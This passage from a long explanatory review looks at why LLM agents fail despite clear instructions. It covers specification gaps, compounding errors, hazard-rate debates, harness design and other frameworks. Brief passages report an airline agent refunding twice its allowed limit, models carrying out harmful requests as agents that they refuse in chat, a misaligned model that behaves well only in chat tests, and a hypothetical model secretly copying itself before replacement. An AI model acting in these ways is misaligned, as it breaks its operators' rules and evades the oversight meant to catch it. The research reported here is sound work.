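GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it rejected any episode that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two human experts reviewed a sample of 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

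Tang and colleagues found that the agent violated an explicit constraint in 38.3% of episodes and misread what the user wanted in 27.0% (an episode could have several symptoms). They attribute 36.5% of episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15.4% to an underspecified instruction. They could not determine the cause in another 26.9%.

In one session, a user asked whether a page could have pagination. The agent added infinite scrolling and described it as pagination, and the user then had to ask how to get to the next page. In another, a user asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The user wanted the whole presentation in landscape, but the agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the slides' format. Both agents acted on a plausible reading of a short request. An underspecified instruction was a cause in 44.1% of the episodes in which the agent misread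 the user.

Unclear instructions may cause more than 15% of failures. Causes were hard to label, with human annotators agreeing with each other on 65% of a sample and GPT-5.4 matching their final labels on 72%. More importantly, the method can't detect a failure that the user never objected to. The log contains no complaint when someone quietly edits the code, accepts a design they wouldn't have chosen, or doesn't notice that something is missing.

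This probably hides more specification failures than violations of explicit rules. A user who has stated a rule has an obvious reason to complain when the agent breaks it, but a user who never stated a preference may just fix the result. The filtering step also removed about 2,700 episodes in which the extractor claimed that the agent had misread the user's intention but the quotations contained no correction. Many of these claims were probably the extractor's own opinions, so rejecting them was reasonable, but some may have been real failures. The 15.4% is best read as a share of the complaints.

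Other agents should fail in the same way, by acting on a plausible but wrong interpretation of something the request leaves open. The rates are less likely to transfer. A programmer writes a request, sees the result soon afterwards and can correct it, or change their mind, in the next message. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was that the user spent extra effort or lost trust. The developer of an email assistant writes one prompt for thousands of messages and is absent when the agent runs. The end user may not know what the developer intended, so the same omission can affect every run until the developer finds it.

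### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix for an unwritten requirement is to write it down. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. Stoica and colleagues recommend writing as if for a stranger who shares none of the context. Shankar similarly advises making a preference clear enough for a human to understand.

An agent can break some of its instructions when its prompt contains many of them. When a prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 3.3 met them 79.7% of the time, so a typical GPT-4o output violated nearly three. In 11.4% of pairs of requirements, adding one made the model at least five percentage points worse at meeting the other. For example, the instruction to make an explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with instructions to describe error handling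 and software dependencies, with drops of up to 41 points.

Such a conflict often arises because the developer wants the explanation to be both simple and complete, but hasn't decided which matters more when it can't be both. Ranking the two would fix this better than repeating each more forcefully. But performance on some rules fell sharply without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples dropped by 81 points as the prompt grew, even though the instruction was clear. A developer who adds rules to close the specification gap can therefore widen the generalisation gap.

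One response is to leave out rules that the model already follows. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that tries different subsets of the requirements and keeps the one that scores best across the full list. In tests with Llama 3.3, this raised the average score by 3.8 percentage points and shortened prompts by more than 40%. However, the model follows the omitted rules only by default, and the next model may not. The researchers therefore advise developers to keep checking every requirement they care about, including those left out of the prompt, and to repeat the checks whenever the prompt or model changes.

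Code can enforce some rules better than a prompt. Stoica and colleagues describe a Chevrolet customer service chatbot that agreed to sell a recent-model car for $1. The company could have known that this price was too low before seeing any output. The researchers suggest setting a minimum price and checking offers against it, which a few lines of code could do without lengthening the prompt.

An output schema works in a similar way. It lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value allowed in each, and software can reject anything that doesn't fit. Stoica and colleagues consider it a weak solution specification because it mostly captures the form of the output, not its meaning. An email assistant could return a valid record with the wrong person in the "sender" field. At the other extreme, a developer can write a formal specification and have software prove that a program satisfies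 it. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that for a messy real-world application, writing such a specification is often harder than writing the program.

Examples are useful when a developer recognises what they want but can't easily describe it, such as the tone of a reply. But they make the prompt longer and can also be ambiguous. If every sample summary is three sentences long and mentions a deadline, the examples alone don't show which of those features the developer cares about.

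When a developer hasn't decided on a requirement, Stoica and colleagues suggest running the same prompt several times and comparing the results. If someone asks for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, some versions may count "the" as well, and seeing the difference leads the person to choose. This takes extra model calls and someone's attention. It can also miss an undecided requirement, because a model with a strong default may make the same choice every time.

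An agent can also ask the user to clarify a request. Stoica and colleagues imagine a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. The model could ask which cities and what form of transport the user means, or it could answer and list its assumptions. Asking works only if the model recognises that a request is ambiguous, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to do so. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) mentions earlier research in which models responded to underspecified requests by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification.

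Frequent questions also remove much of the benefit of delegating work to an agent, and an agent that processes email overnight may have nobody to ask. Listing assumptions is less disruptive, and it is usually good enough when the person only wanted a travel time, since they can ask again. If the agent has already bought the ticket, the list comes too late to prevent a wrong purchase.

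## Why does an agent fail when its instructions are clear?

Suppose an email assistant's prompt tells the model to copy the sender's name from the "From" line. The assistant does this correctly for 980 of 1,000 messages, but for the other 20 it returns a name from a signature or a quoted reply. The prompt is clear enough that a person could follow it without asking a question, so these errors belong to the generalisation gap.

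### How this differs from the train-test gap

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "generalisation" in roughly its machine learning sense in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*. They call an agent generalisable if it performs consistently well across instructions, tasks and environments, especially those absent from its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular job. For example, an agent fine-tuned only on Delta's booking site should also work on Frontier's, which has different prices, seat selection and payment steps.

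Developers measure the generalisation gap against their instruction instead of the training data. Most developers don't know what their model's training data contained, so they can't tell which emails are new to it. Given the same email, the model may also name the right sender in one run and the wrong one in the next. A difference between training data and new data can't explain this inconsistency, because the input hasn't changed.

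Training data matters when an agent works with tools or documents unlike those it was trained on, or when someone has fine-tuned it on a narrow set of cases. Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a financial agent trained on US market data that applies US trading strategies abroad. Some evidence suggests that the type of training matters too. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored higher on agent tasks than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture. He attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

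### What trips up a pipeline

Misleading content is one common cause of failure. Roig read 900 traces from three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases. In one scenario, the agent had to answer a question from a database with six tables, only three of them relevant. In another, it received four spreadsheet files and was not told that three were useless. Roig lists four recurring kinds of failure: being distracted by such material, acting before checking (for instance, guessing a table's column names), replacing a missing item with a similar one, and losing control of long or demanding work. These categories come from one person's reading, and none of the models used extended reasoning.

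Irrelevant text can also cause errors when it looks nothing like the answer. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 400 very easy steps per run. At each step, the model received a record and had to write a running count, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. Over 20 runs, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the codes and sums showed no clear change. A developer who checked only the sums would have thought the extra text was harmless.

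Agents also make mistakes when their inputs are long. In the same task without the extra text, the model also had to flag any record it had seen before. In the second half of the runs, it missed 4 of 100 repeats that came 5 or 40 steps after the original, but 20 of 80 that came 150 steps after, even though the original record was still in its input. It also flagged 39 new records as repeats in the second half, compared with one in the first. Length may not be the only reason, since the number of records to remember also grew, and the model missed fewer repeats at 300 steps (8 of 80) than at 150.

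An agent can also fail because a single call requires too much work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and asked them to look up a list of words and add the numbers. The prompt contained everything the model needed, including which words to look up. The researchers measured how many words a model could handle in one call with at least 80% accuracy. Models that had to answer immediately, including the very large DeepSeek-V3, managed no more than six. Among "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Unlike rules, additions can't conflict with one another, so these results don't show how many separate rules a model can follow in one call.

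Small changes to an agent's tools seem to have little effect on its performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench. When they renamed tool parameters and changed the format of dates and results, most models did almost as well as before. Many had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

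A real change of environment can go well beyond new names and formats. For example, a different booking site may require the steps in another order. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents encounter. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept using a database's old column names in its queries after the columns had changed, because it never looked at the new ones.

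Finally, the same input can produce different results. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness in how the model picks each word. Outcomes still varied, for reasons such as tiny rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, so some of their variation may come from random word choice. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because they have fewer ways to solve a problem.

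### How small errors add up

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
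| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with a given success rate *s*. The answer is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the success rate per step. For a 50% chance of completing the task, this gives 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

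The calculation is useful for intuition, but real steps are rarely independent. Agents often recover from errors, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed. For example, an agent that tries to create a file in a missing folder gets an error message, creates the folder and tries again. Many successful runs in Kapoor and colleagues' logs included failed tool calls.

Errors can also cause more errors, which makes the formula too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models one word per turn and editing the record of their earlier answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models were nearly perfect when all earlier answers were correct, but less accurate when some were wrong. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were unaffected even when every earlier answer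 was wrong.

Serval saw a simpler version of the problem. He added 10 to the model's count once partway through each of 20 runs, and the model carried on from the wrong number every time. When he put the correct count before each later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

An agent with clear instructions often fails because it doesn't detect that one of its actions failed. Wang and colleagues describe a command that failed for lack of permission. The agent continued as if it had worked, issuing further commands that depended on it. Across more than 3,100 traces from web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks, they found that planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the dominant causes of failure as tasks got longer. If long tasks fail for different reasons, a developer can't extrapolate their error rate from short tasks.

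Some runs go wrong suddenly. In *Vending-Bench*, agents run a simulated vending-machine business over very long periods. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's context window was, so a larger window might not prevent them.

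### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent is more likely to fail early or late in a task. Much of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that the risk of failure per minute of human work is constant. Under this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes.

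In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an essay from February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, after a new analysis found that a curve with declining risk fitted every model's results better. If the risk does decline, agents would do better than the constant-risk model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Ord also warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. A developer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a dependable estimate from these curves.

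Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't show that risk declines. Suppose some tasks are risky for an agent and others are safe, and the risk within each task is constant. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes will come from the safe ones, so the overall success rate falls more and more slowly. That looks like declining risk even though no task became safer as the agent worked.

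Zhao's alternative is to run each task more than once. If risk is constant within each task, requiring two successes in a row should halve the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If average risk declines, that length should shrink by more than half. For five frontier models in an earlier METR release, it shrank by less than half, which suggests that risk doesn't decline. This result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in a later release it depends on how METR obtained the human times. The result could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

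### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When an agent attempts a task *k* times, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each of five attempts, pass@5 is more than 99.9% and pass^5 is about 33%.

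An average success rate doesn't show this difference. One agent might always solve the same eight tasks out of ten and always fail the other two, while another might have an 80% chance of solving each of the ten. Both average 80%, but if each task is run five times, the first agent solves eight of the ten tasks on every run, while the second does so for only about a third of them on average. The first is easier to deploy because the developer can give a person the two tasks it always fails.

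In real agents, the outcomes of repeated runs are partly correlated. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A retry therefore helps less often than it would if runs were independent. He also cites a finding that the tasks on which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs are 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than those on which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run.

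Succeeding at least once is enough when something can reliably pick out the good attempt and the failed ones do no damage. A coding agent can write five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests, if the tests are good. An agent that issues refunds can't try five times and keep the best result, so it needs to succeed every time, or at least stop and ask when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction based on autonomy. They say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but isn't acceptable without supervision.

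### What each repair changes

Decomposition, which splits a task into smaller calls, reduces how much text and how many demands the model handles at once. The email assistant could identify the sender in one call, list the requests in a second and choose a category in a third. Each call can also leave out the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't write out their reasoning.

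But each extra call can fail. If one call completes a five-part task correctly 80% of the time, and errors are independent, five separate calls do better only if each succeeds more than about 95.6% of the time. Splitting a document can also separate facts that belong together, such as a symptom on page one and the doctor's correction on page nine. A developer should compare complete pipelines, because every part can look better on its own while the final result gets worse.

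Retrieval can supply a missing fact or replace a long document with the relevant passage, but more context isn't always better. When Serval placed a list of the codes already seen before each new record, the model made about half as many errors in recognising repeats, but its count went wrong in all 20 runs. When the full rules were repeated before each record, the model made an error in recognising repeats within the first 25 steps in all eight runs. A short, exact reminder of the current count worked much better. With the irrelevant text still in place, the model made counting errors in none of the 20 runs with the reminder, compared with 15 of 20 without it. Serval supplied the correct count from outside the model, so a developer would need code that keeps track of it.

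Examples give the model a pattern to continue. They are most useful when they cover cases the model gets wrong, such as a forwarded email with two plausible senders. Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency to continue patterns, which is a good reason to check examples carefully. Examples aren't a complete fix. Sinha and colleagues included some in the prompts for their adding task, but Qwen3-32B still fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it couldn't reason first.

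Code can take over part of the work or check the result. A few lines of code can read the "From" line of an email, so there is little reason to use a model for that. When a model is needed, code can verify that a date exists or that a refund is within the limit, and send failures back for another attempt. Code can't easily detect whether a summary missed an important request. Asking the model to check itself is a weaker substitute. Sinha and colleagues found that self-checking didn't fully remove self-conditioning, and that taking a majority vote among several answers helped only marginally.

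A stronger model can reduce many kinds of error without a redesign, though it may cost more and have different defaults. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can teach behaviour that is hard to describe in a prompt. But as Zhang and colleagues describe, a model that learns one airline's website may do worse than expected on another's, so the developer should test a fine-tuned model on cases unlike those used to train it.

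### Will the gap ever close?

Gupta and Husain claim that the gap will never close completely. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute and impossible to test, because no number of error-free runs can rule out a rare failure. A more useful question is which causes of failure shrink as models improve.

Several of these failures are clearly less severe in larger models or models that reason before answering. Reasoning models can handle hundreds of simple operations in one call, while models that answer directly fail after six. Larger models cope better with long histories, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Most of the models in Rabanser and colleagues' study coped well with tool faults and small changes in format. Serval's results with distracting text come from an 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning, so they are weak evidence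 about the best models of 2026.

Consistency has improved much less. Rabanser and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and outcomes still varied between runs of the same task. Over 24 months of releases, their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success, rose moderately on TAU-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models were only modestly better at handling reworded instructions. Their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate on average, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so other agents may have improved more.

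On a fixed task, a developer can expect the gap to keep shrinking, and may eventually stop seeing failures. But developers tend to give better models longer tasks. By the simple formula above, an agent with a 99% success rate per step fails about 39% of the time on a 50-step task. If its success rate per step rises to 99.9% but the task grows to 500 steps, it still fails about 39% of the time.

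## Which other parties shape an agent's behaviour?

In document analysis, the original setting of the three-party model, answers have no effect on the world until the person who wrote the prompts acts on them. But when an agent serves a company's customers, they send it requests the developer never sees, software turns its output into payments and bookings, and another company usually trained the underlying LLM.

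The three-party model can cover all of this, because customers' messages count as data, and the LLM and its software count as the pipeline. But it then groups very different causes of failure together.

### The end user

The developer and the end user can want different things. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, an airline agent refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. That broke the developer's rule, but a real customer would probably not have complained. The three-party model fits this case well, because in it the developer's rule is the standard and the customer's request is an input.

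It is less helpful when the developer wants customers to get what they ask for, but a customer's request is unclear. The developer can't specify what each customer wants in the prompt, because it differs between customers and may change during the conversation.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built Drift-Bench++, a benchmark to test agents in this situation. They took tasks from WebShop and from the retail and airline sections of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They turned each task into a list of conditions, such as a product's features and maximum price, then had a language model write a request that misstated the list, for example by leaving out a condition or getting a fact wrong.

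The researchers kept a faulty request only if it passed three checks. Two LLM judges, who could see the true conditions, had to identify the same alteration. A program confirmed that the text didn't reveal any information meant to be withheld. The researchers also executed both the true wish and the stated wish to confirm that the fault had the expected effect. For instance, leaving out a requirement should normally make the request match more products.

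The simulated user has limited patience. Each question uses some of it and a rejected proposal uses more, so an agent that asks too much eventually has to act on what it knows. The user may also change their mind, as patience runs down or because of something the agent asked. For example, a user asked whether a stopover is acceptable might realise they would rather fly a day later. The user doesn't state the new preference in full, so the agent has to ask for the rest.

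The main experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and requests with one fault each. The table shows the average success rate over three runs.

| Tasks | Agent never asks | Agent simply asks | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Airline | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Asking helped most in the retail and airline tasks, where the agent changes customers' records. It also helped after the user had changed their mind, when the agent that simply asked succeeded in 56% of retail tasks, compared with 33% for the one that never asked. But some ways of asking lowered the success rate. One published method, Belief Graph, succeeded in 45.6% of WebShop tasks, fewer than the agent that never asked.

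Agents also succeeded without finding out everything the user wanted. On WebShop, the agent that simply asked had more successes with some of what the user wanted still hidden (31%) than with all of it uncovered (19%). Some of the successes with missing information may be good inferences from context, but a developer can't tell them from lucky guesses by the success rate alone.

Real customers may behave differently from these simulated ones. A program decides what each simulated user reveals and when, and the language model mostly puts it into words. To see whether such misunderstandings happen in practice, Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions from an unnamed commercial agent platform. They found some misalignment between request and intent in 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed. The misaligned sessions had lower scores and more tool calls than matched sessions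 without misalignment. The company doesn't allow the data to be released, so outsiders can't check the figures.

The benchmark also leaves out conflicts between users and developers. It tests whether an agent can work out what the user wants, but not what the agent does when the developer has forbidden what the user wants.

Treating the user as a source of data is awkward because a customer's message is only partial evidence of what the customer wants, whereas a transcript contains everything the pipeline is supposed to extract from it. The agent can ask the customer for the rest. A developer who studies only the messages may not find the cause of a failure, because it may depend on a condition the customer never stated.

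The developer still has to decide when the agent should ask. An airline might want its agent to confirm before cancelling a booking but not before choosing a seat. If the prompt doesn't say so, it has an ordinary specification gap.

### The harness and the tools

An agent can choose the right action and still get the wrong result because of the harness, the software that carries the action out. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs (2026) call this the "intent-execution gap". They define it as the harness doing something other than what the model intended, or the model getting a misleading account of what the harness did. "Intended" here means only the evident purpose of the model's output.

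*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, Amazon Science's own summary of the work, gives an example from code editing. To change one occurrence of a piece of text, a model tells the editing tool to replace the old text with the new. If the old text appears in several places, a poorly designed tool changes all of them. Short fragments are also risky because the same characters may appear in a comment or an unrelated line.

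The opposite problem occurs when the harness returns too little information. If it cuts off the end of a long output, it may remove the line reporting that a test failed. It may also report that an edit succeeded without showing the model what changed.

Gupta and colleagues built a harness, Simple Strands Agent, that addresses these problems. It rejects an edit that matches several places and prompts the model for a more specific one. After a successful edit, it shows the model which lines were added and removed. It cuts the middle out of outputs that are too long. According to Amazon Science, showing the changes is not enough on its own, because the wrong edit has already been made by then. The agent then needs more steps to undo it, and the record of the mistake stays in its context and can mislead it later.

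"Intent-execution gap" describes ZenML's case of the unhelpful HTTP error message more precisely than "specification failure", and it draws the developer's attention to what the tool returned.

Gupta and colleagues ran their harness with 38 models on four benchmarks of coding and command-line tasks. They compared the results with 66 published scores, mostly from the companies that made the models. Their harness matched or beat 61 of the 66, allowing for statistical uncertainty. They conclude that closing the intent-execution gap is enough to reach these scores without tuning the agent for each task.

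The result shows that a simple harness with careful feedback can work very well, but it is weaker evidence that the feedback was the reason. In the main text, the researchers don't measure the gap directly or report what happens when they remove the safer editing or the fuller feedback. The Amazon harness also consistently did better than mini-SWE-agent, a popular open-source alternative, on one benchmark. But mini-SWE-agent used the same prompts and tools for every model, while the Amazon harness adapted some of them to each model family.

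Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a harness in which they could change one component at a time, and tested 176 combinations with four models (three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model). The tasks involved fixing bugs in real software projects and working in a command line.

One component was context management, which shortens the history of a run to fit in the model's context window. Without it, the harness stopped with an error as soon as the history became too long, even if the agent was making good progress. Context management helped most when the window was small, mainly by preventing these errors. One version also saved the removed material so that models could retrieve it, but they rarely did, and this version was no more accurate.

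The effects of the other components depended on the model. A tool for keeping a written plan helped weaker models complete more tasks. For stronger models, it mainly saved money by reducing unnecessary checks after an edit. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while models that were good at it could work as well with the shell alone, at lower cost. A developer therefore can't assume that a harness that works well with one model will suit another.

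Tools can also belong to someone outside the team. A booking company may change the format of its results, or a database administrator may rename the columns, as happened to the agent Wang and colleagues describe. In the three-party model, a tool's description is part of the pipeline but its results are data, so one change by an outside company can affect both.

The computers an agent runs on also affect its results. Terminal-Bench 2 limits the memory and time available for each task, and Gupta and colleagues found that removing these limits raised success rates by roughly 5–10%. When several agents shared a machine's network connection, downloads took longer and left less time for the task. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it ran out of time this way or because it didn't know what to do.

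### The model and the company that trained it

Developers can usually choose a model but can't get a list of its defaults, so they often discover a default only when they change models. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models sometimes reasoned for too long before checking anything, and that telling them to "make 50+ tool calls" helped. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok models frequently made empty tool calls until they reached 50. A looser instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for those models.

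This problem came from a difference between models rather than a specification gap. The prompt gave only a number when the developer wanted useful tool calls, but the same words had worked with Claude. Gupta and colleagues attribute such preferences to training. The format of a tool's results can cause similar trouble. Most models benefited from seeing line numbers in a file, but Grok had difficulty separating the numbers from the text.

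Models can also behave differently while achieving the same results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes. Gupta and colleagues compared the code at each step with repairs known to work, and found that Gemini lost progress it had already made about three times as often as Opus. Opus ran the project's own tests heavily towards the end, while Gemini relied on temporary tests it wrote itself.

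*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) also reports that behaviour varies with the model, the harness and how much reasoning the model is set to do, even among agents with similar success rates. However, the study used only one benchmark and compared overall success rates, so agents with similar rates may have solved different tasks.

For a coding agent, backtracking mostly takes extra time and money. An agent that makes and cancels real bookings before finding the right one would do more harm, even if its final answers were just as good.

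Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that asking a model about its defaults is a poor way for developers to learn what an agent will do. They criticise safety tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do or which action is right. In one such test, the model must imagine being a babysitter and choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal.

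Predicting an agent's behaviour from a model's questionnaire answers assumes that the model behaves the same way inside a harness, where its situation is very different. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that a company is about to replace. A questionnaire would state this fact and ask the model whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent might learn this from one email among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it had a choice to make.

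Besides picking an answer, the agent can build a plan from many small actions that each look harmless, and it reacts to the results as it goes. The harness may also prompt it to plan or give it a memory of earlier sessions. Any of these differences could change its behaviour.

In one set of experiments, models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests as agents, even without any special trick in the prompt. In another study, researchers trained a misaligned model with a standard method based on human preferences. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

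Some of their other evidence is less relevant because it concerns how a harness changes what a model is able to do, not what it is inclined to do. In a number puzzle called Game of 24, for instance, a harness that organised the model's reasoning raised its success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young ran no new experiments, and they describe the evidence as preliminary and the question as open. Their case against taking a model's answers literally is strong, but their case against using questionnaires to compare models is weaker. Even if agents comply with harmful requests more often than their chat answers suggest, the model with the safest answers might still make the safest agent. To test this, researchers would need to rank many models by their answers and by their behaviour as agents, then compare the rankings.

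A model's statement that it would never refund more than the limit is weak evidence of what it will do with a refund tool and an angry customer, so developers need to test the whole agent. The company that trained the model can't do this for them, because other people build most of the harnesses it will run in.

### How other frameworks divide the problem

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) describes three gaps in what a person knows when writing a prompt. The capability gap is not knowing what task to set that the model can accomplish. The instruction gap is not knowing how to tell the model to do it. The intentionality gap is not knowing what output to expect. For example, someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may not have considered how long the toast should be or that it should mention Taylor's retirement.

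This division draws attention to what people believe about the LLM. A developer may know exactly what they want and understand their data, but ask for more than the LLM can do in one call. The three-party model would class the resulting errors as generalisation failures, which is accurate but leaves out the developer's misjudgement of what the LLM could do.

*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* claims that, for document processing, the gulf of envisioning includes all three newer gaps, which seems too generous. A developer who foresees that a model will misread some long transcripts may still get those errors. The gulf of envisioning covers the developer's ignorance of generalisation failures, but not the failures themselves. It also barely covers the harness, since Subramonyam and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who write a prompt and read the response.

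Safety researchers at DeepMind proposed another division in 2018. The ideal specification is what people wish the system would do, the design specification is the blueprint its builders use, and the revealed specification is what its behaviour shows it to be doing. An agent's prompt is part of its design specification, so the difference between ideal and design is close to the specification gap, and the difference between design and revealed is close to the generalisation gap.

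DeepMind's division shows that a system can follow a bad blueprint perfectly, but it has no category for the developer's ignorance of the data. It also treats the system's behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish the model's mistakes from the harness's. The table shows roughly how each framework would classify five failures.

| Failure | Three-party model | Gulf of envisioning | DeepMind's specifications |
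|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't give a length for summaries | Specification | Instruction | Ideal and design differ |
| The developer has never seen a forwarded email | Comprehension | No clear place | No place |
| The model sometimes names the wrong sender despite a clear prompt | Generalisation | Intentionality, if the developer didn't expect it | Design and revealed differ |
| The editing tool changes four passages instead of one | Generalisation | No place | Design and revealed differ |
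| A customer's wishes change without the agent being told | No clear place | Instruction, if the customer is the one prompting | Depends on whose wishes are the ideal |

### When should a party be added?

The best reason to add a party is that considering only the three gaps can lead to the wrong repair. When an editing tool changes four passages instead of one, making the tool reject ambiguous edits is more reliable than using a stronger model or splitting the task, though either might help. Those two are the usual repairs because the error looks like a generalisation failure: the instructions were clear and the result was wrong.

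The main argument against adding more parties is that the number of possible gaps grows quickly. With *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three parties have three possible gaps, five have ten and seven have 21. Many of these would rarely be useful. More categories would probably also make it harder for people to agree on causes, which the annotators in Tang and colleagues' study already found difficult.

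*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* identifies data workers, model developers, end users and indirect stakeholders. When a doctor uses a language model to write clinical notes, the patient is an indirect stakeholder, because an error may harm them even though they never use the system. This list is useful for deciding whose interests to consider. It is less useful for finding a fault, since knowing the patient's interests doesn't help determine whether the prompt, the model or the software caused the error.

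One possible test for whether a party counts as separate is whether it can change while the others stay fixed. The end user passes, because thousands of customers with different wishes may use an identical agent, and any of them may change their mind halfway through. The harness also passes, since Fan and colleagues changed its components while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

The model also deserves its own place, because a developer can often replace it without rewriting the prompt or the tools. The company that trained the model can share that place, since a change in training matters to the developer only if it changes the model. Outside tools deserve their own place when another organisation can change them without telling the developer. Otherwise, they are simpler to count as part of the harness.

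The test is hard to apply strictly. When Fan and colleagues removed the ready-made file tools, they also removed the tools' automatic checks, so they caution that their result applies to the whole interface. Gupta and colleagues compared models in almost the same harness, but adapted some prompts and tools for each model family.

The first condition is also too broad. A developer can change how long a model reasons, or how much memory the computer has, without changing anything else. Both can affect behaviour, but counting every such setting as a party would make the framework unmanageable. A sensible second condition is that a party must have its own wishes or need a different kind of repair. End users have their own wishes. The model and the harness need different kinds of repair, because a team replaces or retrains a model but debugs a harness like any other software. Reasoning time can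 remain a setting of the model, and memory a setting of the harness.

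## Why is it hard to tell which gap caused a failure?

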